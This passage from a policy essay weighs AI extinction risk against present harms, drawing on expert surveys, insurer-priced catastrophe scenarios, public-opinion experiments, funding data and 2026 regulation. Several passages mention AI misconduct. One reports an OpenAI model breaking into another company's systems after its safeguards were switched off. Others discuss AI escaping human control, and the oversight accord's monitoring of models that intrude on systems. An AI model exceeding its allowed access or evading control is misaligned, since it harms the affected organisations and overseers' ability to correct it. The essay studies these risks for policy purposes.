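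Level 5, the top level, also includes threats to humanity's existence, so an expert who expects a very costly cyberattack and one who expects extinction would both give it points. The loss of 8 billion lives is 8,000 times the loss of a million, but both receive the same score. The study therefore doesn't show how the experts would rank extinction against other harms.

A better scale might not make the ranking reliable. Discussion over several rounds can correct misunderstandings, such as two people reading a definition differently, but it cannot supply evidence that nobody in the group has. Seeing each other's answers also makes the experts' errors less independent. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks without historical precedents. They also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually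 worried, and that the panel members were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for a second set of ratings that assumed practical and cost-effective efforts to address the risks, but did not ask how easily governments could reduce each risk. In the second set, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm fell by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities (to 12%) and competitive dynamics (to 7%). This may mean that experts think these problems are easier to solve, or only that higher estimates have further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues could not tell which. The survey also left out what the efforts would cost, so it cannot show where an extra million dollars would do the most good.

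The results are still useful for some decisions. A regulator that had ignored power centralisation would learn that specialists consider it about as serious as AI-assisted weapons. It could reasonably study the problem more closely, without treating a difference of 0.02 points as a reason to move money.

### Written scenarios and insurers' estimates

The experts in the Delphi study rated very broad categories, so two people rating "dangerous capabilities" may have imagined quite different events. Carpenter and colleagues propose a more specific method called dark speculation. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each is and how much damage it would do.

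American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario gives the date, the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium, and the wind direction. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which buildings it covers in the area and how many people work there.

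For AI, the procedure would be:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates using any real incidents.
4. The agency combines the results into an estimate of total risk.
5. It publishes the account and the estimates.
6. It writes another account and repeats the process.

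For each kind of catastrophe, the expected loss is the estimated frequency multiplied by the average loss, and the agency adds these up.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to control exaggeration. Writers have good reason to make a story frightening, and a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who did not help write the story are freer to give the event a probability close to zero.

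A detailed story can also show where someone could intervene. In one example by Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. If AI companies monitored their systems for such requests, a suspicious request could prompt the authorities to check laboratories for the necessary materials. Underwriters could then price the story with and without the monitoring. The difference would be an estimate of how much the monitoring reduces the risk, which is missing from both the Delphi study and the forecasting tournament.

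However, the terrorism precedent supports only half of the method. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off, and they are not asked how likely the bomb is. Insurers use real claims to practise estimating losses from a known explosion, but nobody has had the chance to practise estimating the probability of an unprecedented AI catastrophe.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that until a catastrophe happens, "there is no reality check" on the estimates. Their basic model assumes that errors in the estimates average zero, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If underwriters share a bias, pricing more stories will not remove it. The method also leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and each new kind that writers imagine adds to the total. An agency with many writers could therefore report a higher risk than an agency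 with few, even if both studied the same technology.

The method would still improve on a single number for extinction, because people could see which story they disagreed about and why. It works best for sudden events whose losses insurers can price. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave out slow and continuous changes in risk, which excludes the gradual loss of public trust and much of the harm from the concentration of power. An agency that used their estimates to rank AI's dangers would have to assess those harms another way.

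## Whether attention to extinction takes attention from present harms

Governments can guard against extinction and deal with present harms at the same time, unless work on one takes away from work on the other. Many critics of doomsday warnings argue that it does, because extinction is such a dramatic subject that it draws attention and money away from efforts to address fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. This effect is known as *crowding out*.

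Even if attention to extinction takes attention from present harms, that doesn't settle which concern should come first. Moving an official from deepfake fraud to extinction risk is a mistake only if the official was doing more good before, and judging that requires a ranking of the two concerns, which we lack. But if the effect is strong, even an inexpensive precaution against extinction reduces attention to present harms, and addressing both is harder than it seems.

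### From the *Nature* editorial to autumn 2026

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". *Nature*'s editors responded in June with the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price quotes the editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* and replies that people can care about both.

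Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that concern about extinction would shift money and legislators' attention away from present harms. Blake Richards and three other researchers suggested in the magazine *Noema* that this could happen because institutions have limited attention and people copy each other's choice of what to attend to. Britain's House of Lords also warned policymakers not to be distracted by exaggerated fears for human existence, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

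Attention is limited, but attention to extinction need not come at the expense of AI's present harms. A parliament that spends a day on extinction might otherwise have spent it on farm subsidies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the claim that extinction talk is a distraction by examining whether each supposed effect of the talk is real, was caused by it, and distracts anyone from current harms. One supposed effect is more investment in AI. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction.

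The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued most directly that attention to extinction crowds out other concerns. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he told Mills in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026), but he feared that nobody would be able to talk about anything else. He wanted governments to encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, and he thought the panic was hiding AI's possible benefits, such as better tutoring.

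In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) credited Coxon with revealing what people inside the leading companies think, and defended him against personal attacks. In his main complaint, which was about money and power, he argued that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made those companies richer because investors respond to each warning by putting in billions more.

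In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He called for urgent laws on fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright and political deepfakes, and cited the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's view that existential claims may be a convenient smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball also objected to news reports that an OpenAI model had "gone rogue" when it broke into another company's systems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had pointed out that OpenAI's engineers had switched off safeguards and left the model a route to the internet. In October, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball added that society had let the AI industry set the terms of the debate.

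In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said that company leaders describe their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that courts will not hold them liable under existing laws.

Marcus and Gebru are describing what happens to companies' wealth and legal duties, so both could be right even if the public worried about present harms as much as ever. Mollick's claim is about attention, which can mean at least four things: public concern, news coverage, legislators' time, and the money and researchers available. One can fall while another rises, for example if newspapers ran fewer stories about biased algorithms in the same year that a regulator hired more people to investigate them.

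### Public concern

The best evidence is on public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

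The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group on existential risks, one on immediate risks and one on AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

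The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An effect of +0.28 means the average rating was 0.28 points higher. The P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and the adjusted value allows for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
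| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
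| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, although only the one from Study 1 is clearly different from zero after adjustment. If anything, people who read about extinction were slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harms too. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact, whatever they had read.

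The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. People who had read about extinction may have thought that bias and misinformation mattered less by comparison. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. A 95% interval for its effect, calculated from the P-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's looks unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which describes their results better than the unqualified denial in their title.

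The experiments are a weak test of some forms of crowding out. Participants could rate every risk highly, whereas editors have limited space on the front page and ministers have limited budgets. The control group read nothing, but in the news a story about extinction may replace one about discrimination. Comparing the participants who read existential headlines with those who read about immediate risks would be a fairer test of this effect. Participants also gave their ratings after reading five headlines once, so the experiments did not measure the effect of weeks of alarming news.

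The participants were members of the public, so the experiments cannot show how lawmakers or funders respond. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that the long-term discussion is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the question contested and likewise says that the result does not settle the effects on funding, expertise or regulators' agendas. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

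Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

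If talk of extinction made people forget ordinary harms, the 53% should probably have fallen. However, a stable figure could also hide two changes that cancelled out, and daily harm is a vague category. Fear of job losses was already growing before Coxon resigned. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* cites Pew Research figures showing that the share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The fear was still prominent during the alarm, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

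People who believe that AI may cause extinction also do not necessarily treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. Their belief can hardly have displaced many of their other political priorities, at least before September.

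### Which warnings make people act

Concern matters more to a legislature if it leads people to sign petitions or call their representatives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages addressed each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

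Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. The pattern varied a little by age, and existential risk came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously and want stronger AI regulation, so a different result would have suited their cause better. But they were also looking for a campaign strategy, and they recommend building support for regulation by appealing to worries about jobs and children.

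The method only compares messages with each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six made people more willing to act. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said on a theme, and a single badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. The test also did not show whether hearing about extinction makes people less responsive to a later message about children.

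If extinction messages rarely move people to act, they are unlikely to draw activists away from campaigns on present harms, or to create much popular pressure for regulating AI in general. But the test took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation, and a warning from a company insider may be more persuasive than a campaign slogan.

### News coverage

Amber Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI in September 2026. Sinha says this has happened at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. These are one commentator's impressions, but they suggest that coverage of safety concerns comes in short bursts. If so, how much it crowds out other news over a whole year would depend on what editors publish between the bursts.

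Coverage of extinction can also be poor without being excessive. Ball, for example, complained that interviewers did not ask Hubinger how he had arrived at 10%. Publishing fewer stories about extinction would not fix that.

Interest in extinction from AI surged in spring 2023. During and after the surge, people searched the internet for well-known critics of present harms, and for organisations working on those harms, about as often as before or more often. Searches for algorithmic bias increased. Searches are an imperfect substitute for a count of news stories, since they show what readers look for rather than what editors print.

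A regression on Google search data from January 2022 onwards gives similar results. It holds general interest in AI constant and estimates how searches on 14 topics change when searches about existential risk rise by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation). Interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and in "AI ethics" by 0.1. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and in the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, by 0.4. The effects on the other ten topics could not be distinguished from zero. The regression assumes that nothing else affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so it is only weak evidence against a large effect in either direction.

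Later data suggest that a present harm raised public interest in regulation more than warnings of extinction had. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through 2025, despite the statement of May 2023 and an international summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

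### Legislators' time

A committee can hold only so many hearings, so it is more plausible that extinction crowds out present harms among legislators than among the public. But present harms do not appear to have dropped off the agenda in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more speculative dangers. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference, among other subjects. Introducing a bill takes little time, however, and most bills never become law.

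The summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 is better evidence that attention to extinction crowds out attention to present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down present harms, which they thought other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle. That division of labour is reasonable if those other bodies do the work, but a prime minister's time at a summit is still limited.

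Arvind Narayanan doubts extinction forecasts, which might incline him towards the distraction argument, but he has said publicly that he was wrong about it. He thinks neither the public nor advocacy groups have been distracted from present harms. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since the 2023 executive order, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

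California's legislation in autumn 2025 fits this view. The state enacted one law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems and another on companion chatbots. But these laws do not show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have passed a third law, on biased hiring software, or no AI laws at all.

Even a complete record of hearings and bills would not settle Gebru's objection, because a government could spend plenty of time on AI and still pass a weak law that companies helped to write. To test her claim, researchers would need to compare what companies lobbied for with what the law finally required, and check whether new rules replaced stronger existing duties.

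### Money and researchers

Grants made in 2023 show no sudden loss of funding for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, without giving a timetable.

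Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect choices they made before extinction became a popular subject. The figures also cover only a few well-known organisations, so they would not include a small group that never received a grant.

Comparable information for later years is scarce. Marcus guesses that "Doomers" have received close to a billion dollars or more. That is plausible as a total over several years, given Shulman and Thornley's estimate that under $100 million a year goes to preventing an AI catastrophe. But it does not show how much of the money would otherwise have gone to reducing AI's present harms. A donor who worries about extinction might instead have paid for pandemic research or malaria nets.

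Research on extinction draws people away from research on present harms only if they would otherwise have worked on those harms. A doctoral student who spends five years on controlling advanced AI cannot spend those years on bias in medical software, but if the student would otherwise have joined an advertising company, research on bias has not lost a researcher. Investigators could survey new researchers about what else they seriously considered, and use university records to check whether departments replaced posts in one field with posts in the other.

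### When one alarm helps the other cause

Alarm about extinction could also increase support for regulating all kinds of AI. Someone frightened by Coxon's warning may decide that AI companies need supervision and then support rules on deepfakes as well. In 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

There are some signs of this spillover. In Hoes and Gilardi's Study 1, headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But without earlier results for the same question, we can't tell how much of that support came from the alarm.

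Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen calling for mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime". Whether such testing would help with present harms depends on what it covers. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon, for example, does nothing for someone denied a loan by a biased algorithm.

Crowding out and spillover can happen together. Let T be the number of hearings a legislature holds in a year, a the share of them about AI, and h the share of AI hearings that concern present harms. The number of hearings on present harms is then:

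T × a × h

Crowding out within AI policy lowers h, while spillover raises a. Suppose a legislature holds 100 hearings, of which 5 are about AI and 4 of those concern present harms. After an alarm about extinction, it holds 10 hearings on AI, 5 of them on present harms. The share of AI hearings that concern present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but their number has risen from 4 to 5. The loss has fallen on subjects other than AI, which went from 95 hearings to 90, although someone who follows only AI policy would see crowding out.

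To tell which effect is larger, researchers would therefore need to count the hearings, news stories, enforcement staff and grants devoted to present harms, not just their share of the total. They would also need to estimate what those numbers would have been without the alarm. They could do this by comparing legislatures or newspapers that gave Coxon a lot of attention with similar ones that gave him little. His resignation is more useful to study than the OpenAI break-in, because the break-in was itself a present harm and could have led to new cybersecurity rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

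Researchers could measure the trade-off experimentally by giving some legislators' staff a briefing on extinction and others one on an unrelated subject, then asking them all to divide 20 hearings among extinction, present AI harms and everything else. The group briefed on extinction should assign fewer hearings to present harms if attention to extinction crowds them out, and more if that attention spills over to them. The "everything else" category is essential because without it, each hearing on extinction would have to replace one on present harms.

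Partisanship could change the result over time. The share of American liberals who worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If voters come to see worry about AI as a liberal cause, alarm about extinction might increase support for rules on present harms among liberals and reduce it among conservatives. Overall public support for those rules could then rise while a closely divided legislature became less likely to pass them.

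## Dividing governance effort without a ranking

The evidence that attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms is weak, so a government can reasonably work on both. It still has to decide how much money, staff and legal authority to give each, and no calculation that everyone accepts will settle this. Researchers, companies and funders have proposed or used at least five simpler rules, all of which work badly in some circumstances.

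### Observable harms first

El Louadi wants governments to redirect their effort towards lost jobs, bias and the concentration of computing power, all of which people can already observe. The argument rests partly on doubts about superintelligence and partly on the claim that officials cannot design controls for a kind of system that does not exist. El Louadi also argues that talk of extinction helps dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy law, and that it leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

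The point about design is the strongest of these. A regulator can test a hiring program for bias this year but cannot test a superintelligence. However, some preparations, such as requiring developers to report dangerous incidents, don't depend on what future systems will look like.

The rule works for harms that start small and grow slowly, because officials can move money as evidence comes in. It fails when the first clear evidence of a harm comes too late to prevent the rest, as might happen if an AI system escaped human control.

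The list of observed risks can also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, El Louadi stressed that people, not AI models, had produced every major advance in AI design. By June 2026, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, which El Louadi took as a sign of diminishing returns. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

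### Robust measures and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose *robust measures*, meaning policies worth having across the whole range of probabilities in dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they made resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, their main approach to catastrophic risk. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with the researcher Rishi Bommasani and published in November 2026, they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and write that it "must become central". They want a broad portfolio of defences, in which making AI systems pursue the right goals is only one part.

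The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, explains what this would involve. When malicious programs began spreading across the internet, companies paid people to report security flaws, tested software automatically and repaired it faster, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend this kind of protection to schools, hospitals and power grids. They also propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help protect against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

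Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI capabilities from people who would misuse them by restricting who may release or use a model. Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they think that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay the spread of these capabilities by only a few months, governments need to use that time to strengthen their defences.

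RAND, an American research institute, gives an economic reason for a similar policy. The costs of accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what a country gains from AI, so managing those costs well may become a competitive advantage.

Whether a measure is robust depends mostly on its present benefits. If it costs C and would remove a fraction e of a possible loss L, it is worth having at every disputed probability when:

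present benefits + (lowest p × e × L) > C

If the lowest credible probability of extinction, p, is close to zero, the present benefits have to cover nearly the whole cost. If securing hospital computers costs $100 million and prevents $150 million of damage from ordinary attacks, it passes the test whatever the value of p. A licensing system for advanced AI that costs $10 billion and has no present benefits fails at the bottom of the range, even if its expected benefits would far exceed its cost at 12%.

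Robust measures may therefore be far from enough if the risk is high. Suppose they halve the probability of extinction. Few people would ask for more if it fell from 0.01% to 0.005%, but almost nobody would accept a fall from 12% to only 6%. In the second case, the rule allows no further measures, because it excludes any that are worthwhile only if the risk is high.

Expecting even to halve the risk may be too optimistic if the danger is loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience mainly as a defence against people who misuse AI. Screening DNA orders would hinder a terrorist, but an AI system far more capable than the people defending against it might find another way to cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is a coherent idea. Anyone who does not share that doubt has reason to want stronger measures in addition to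 resilience.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition will not be smooth and that limits on access might help in the short run. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the American federal government does poorly. But they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### Fixed shares for rival worldviews

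A funder that cannot decide which view of AI is right can give part of its budget to each. The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has followed a version of this approach, which it calls worldview diversification. It commits substantial sums to each worldview it finds plausible instead of funding only the one with the highest expected value.

The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, distinguishes people who think AI is mostly hype, people who expect systems that humans may be unable to control, and people who see AI as a powerful but normal technology. A ministry with $90 million could give each group $30 million to spend on what it considers most useful, although the briefing book does not propose dividing money this way.

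Fixed shares limit how badly the ministry can do. In the earlier example, hospital repairs save 200 lives and research on controlling AI saves between 0.8 and 96,000. An equal split would save between about 100 and 48,100 lives, ignoring the cost of running both.

But the shares depend on how officials count the worldviews. If they divide the people who consider AI a normal technology into supporters of resilience and supporters of consumer protection, the share for people worried about control falls from a third to a quarter, even though no evidence has changed. Private donors can settle such questions as they like, but a government would face lobbying from every group that wanted to be counted as a separate worldview.

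Fixed shares also fail when a decision can't be divided. A ministry can spend a third of its grants on safety research, but it can't split a decision about whether to release a dangerous model. If the shares really are fixed, they also can't be adjusted to new evidence, so the money would go to the same places even if AI progress stalled for 20 years or a system nearly escaped control.

### Urgency against consequence

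A programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the group that produced it, which included companies, universities and public bodies. The report uses a grid with two dimensions to sort situations by the kind of response they need. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

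| | Localised effects | Widespread, lasting effects |
|---|---|---|
| **High urgency** | Contain the harm quickly, warn people and help victims | Test before deployment, restrict or postpone use, keep the means to shut systems down |
| **Lower urgency** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

A wave of deepfake scams would belong in the top left, since each scam affects few people but criminals can copy it quickly. The effects of AI on employment would belong in the bottom right. Qiao and colleagues apply the grid to situations rather than whole categories of risk, so one cyberattack might need only routine repairs while another might threaten a national power grid. They recommend regular reviews because a situation can move on the grid as AI or safeguards improve.

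The grid is useful because different problems need different tools. A police fraud unit and a laboratory that tests advanced models do different work, so officials can see that they need both. They cannot use the grid to decide how large each should be, because Qiao and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive will also disagree about how urgent it is.

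Neither dimension measures probability, so an alien invasion could score highly on both. The grid needs a separate test of plausibility, as a precautionary rule does. Qiao and colleagues do assess the evidence for each category of risk, and find that the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgment.

Officials also have to avoid confusing publicity with urgency. The OECD monitor, for example, tracks news coverage. Its number of records rose from about 2,700 for 2024 to about 4,600 for 2025, and had already exceeded 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026.

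### Modest action now, stronger action on a trigger

Governments could also take inexpensive steps now and agree in advance on what evidence would justify stronger ones. Amodei describes much of the earlier work on AI safety policy this way, saying that many advocates, including Anthropic, sought measures that kept options open, prepared for a fast reaction or helped the public see what was coming. His examples include transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs, but he says these measures are not enough.

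In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reach a similar position, though they start from greater uncertainty. They find evidence of rapid progress towards AI that can do AI research by itself, but are less sure how much this would speed up AI development or create severe risks. They still conclude that some preparation is warranted. *Radical Optionality* adds that postponing a decision has its own risks, and that leaving safety to the market has serious limits even though companies have good reasons to avoid disasters.

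A trigger can help people agree on a measure even if they still disagree about the probability of extinction. Suppose a warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing if AI is going to cause extinction and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, someone who started at 0.38%, the median estimate among the tournament's superforecasters, should move to about 3.3%, and someone who started at 12% should move to about 55%. Their estimates still differ, but both would now support a measure whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks at any probability above 2%. They could have agreed beforehand to adopt it if the sign appeared.

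The rule fails if the warning comes too late or never comes. A trigger works only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from the warning to the harm

If officials need three months to confirm a warning and legislators need two years to pass a law, the response will come too late for a harm that occurs after one year. If the legislature had already given a regulator the necessary powers, and the regulator needed a month to use them, the response would take four months.

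A trigger based on incidents also requires countries to collect incident reports. Qiao and colleagues assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern advanced AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

Events in September 2026 show why the trigger has to be specific. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that faster progress since roughly the summer had convinced him that developers must slow down. No law specified what pace of progress would require a response, so his essay began an argument about whether to act. With an agreed trigger, most of that argument would have happened earlier, when less money depended on the outcome. Companies might still have pressed the government to raise the threshold as they approached it.

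### What better information is worth

If officials know too little to rank two programmes, paying for research seems sensible. Its value depends on what they would do differently once they had the answer.

Suppose the ministry thinks that the two extreme cases for programme B, 0.8 lives and 96,000 lives, are equally likely, and that nothing in between is possible. The *value of information* is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the average result of choosing now:

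1. Choosing now, the ministry picks B, which saves an average of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 96,000 = 48,000.4 lives. A would save only 200.
2. If it learns the truth first, it picks A in the low case and B in the high case, saving an average of ½ × 200 + ½ × 96,000 = 48,100 lives.
3. The information is worth the difference, about 100 lives.

The gain is small because the ministry would have funded B anyway. Knowing the truth helps only in the low case, where A saves 199 more lives than B. If the ministry paid for the research out of B's budget, it should spend no more than about 0.2% of that budget.

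Real research is also less reliable than this. Suppose a study identifies the correct case 99% of the time and reports that the low case is true. There is still a 1% chance that B would save 96,000 lives, so B saves about 961 lives on average and remains the better choice. The study has no value for this purpose because it could not change the decision. To do so, it would have to be right more than about 99.8% of the time.

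This result applies only to a choice between two programmes of fixed size. If the ministry had to make the same choice for ten budgets instead of one, the information would be worth about 1,000 lives.

Learning which case is true could be worth much more if the ministry had a different kind of response available. Suppose a temporary halt to the most advanced AI projects would cause 30,000 deaths by delaying medical treatments. In the high case it would save 50,000 lives beyond those that B saves, and in the low case it would save none. Without more information, the ministry should reject the halt, because it would save 25,000 lives on average but cause 30,000 deaths. If the ministry could learn which case is true first, it would order the halt only in the high case, for a net gain of 20,000 lives. The high case has a 50% chance, so the information is worth 10,000 lives, a hundred times as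 much as in the choice between A and B.

Research can also show which response would work. Governments should screen DNA orders if the main danger is terrorists using AI to design a disease, but watch AI companies' research if it is AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can check them. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Repeating such tests as models improve could trigger stronger action, even if the tests never produced an agreed probability of extinction.

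### Measures in force and proposed in 2026

Governments have not adopted any of the five rules as such, but their measures divide effort between present harms and extreme risks. The table shows where these measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord: outside auditors | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Extreme risks, and hacking by AI systems |
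| Amodei's legislative principles | Proposal | Extreme risks |
| EU AI Act: banned uses | In force | Present harms |
| EU AI Act: transparency duties | In force since 2 August 2026 | Present harms |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Present harms |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | In force; EU enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Both |

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and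 chemical threats, as well as models that break into computer systems in ways their developers did not intend.
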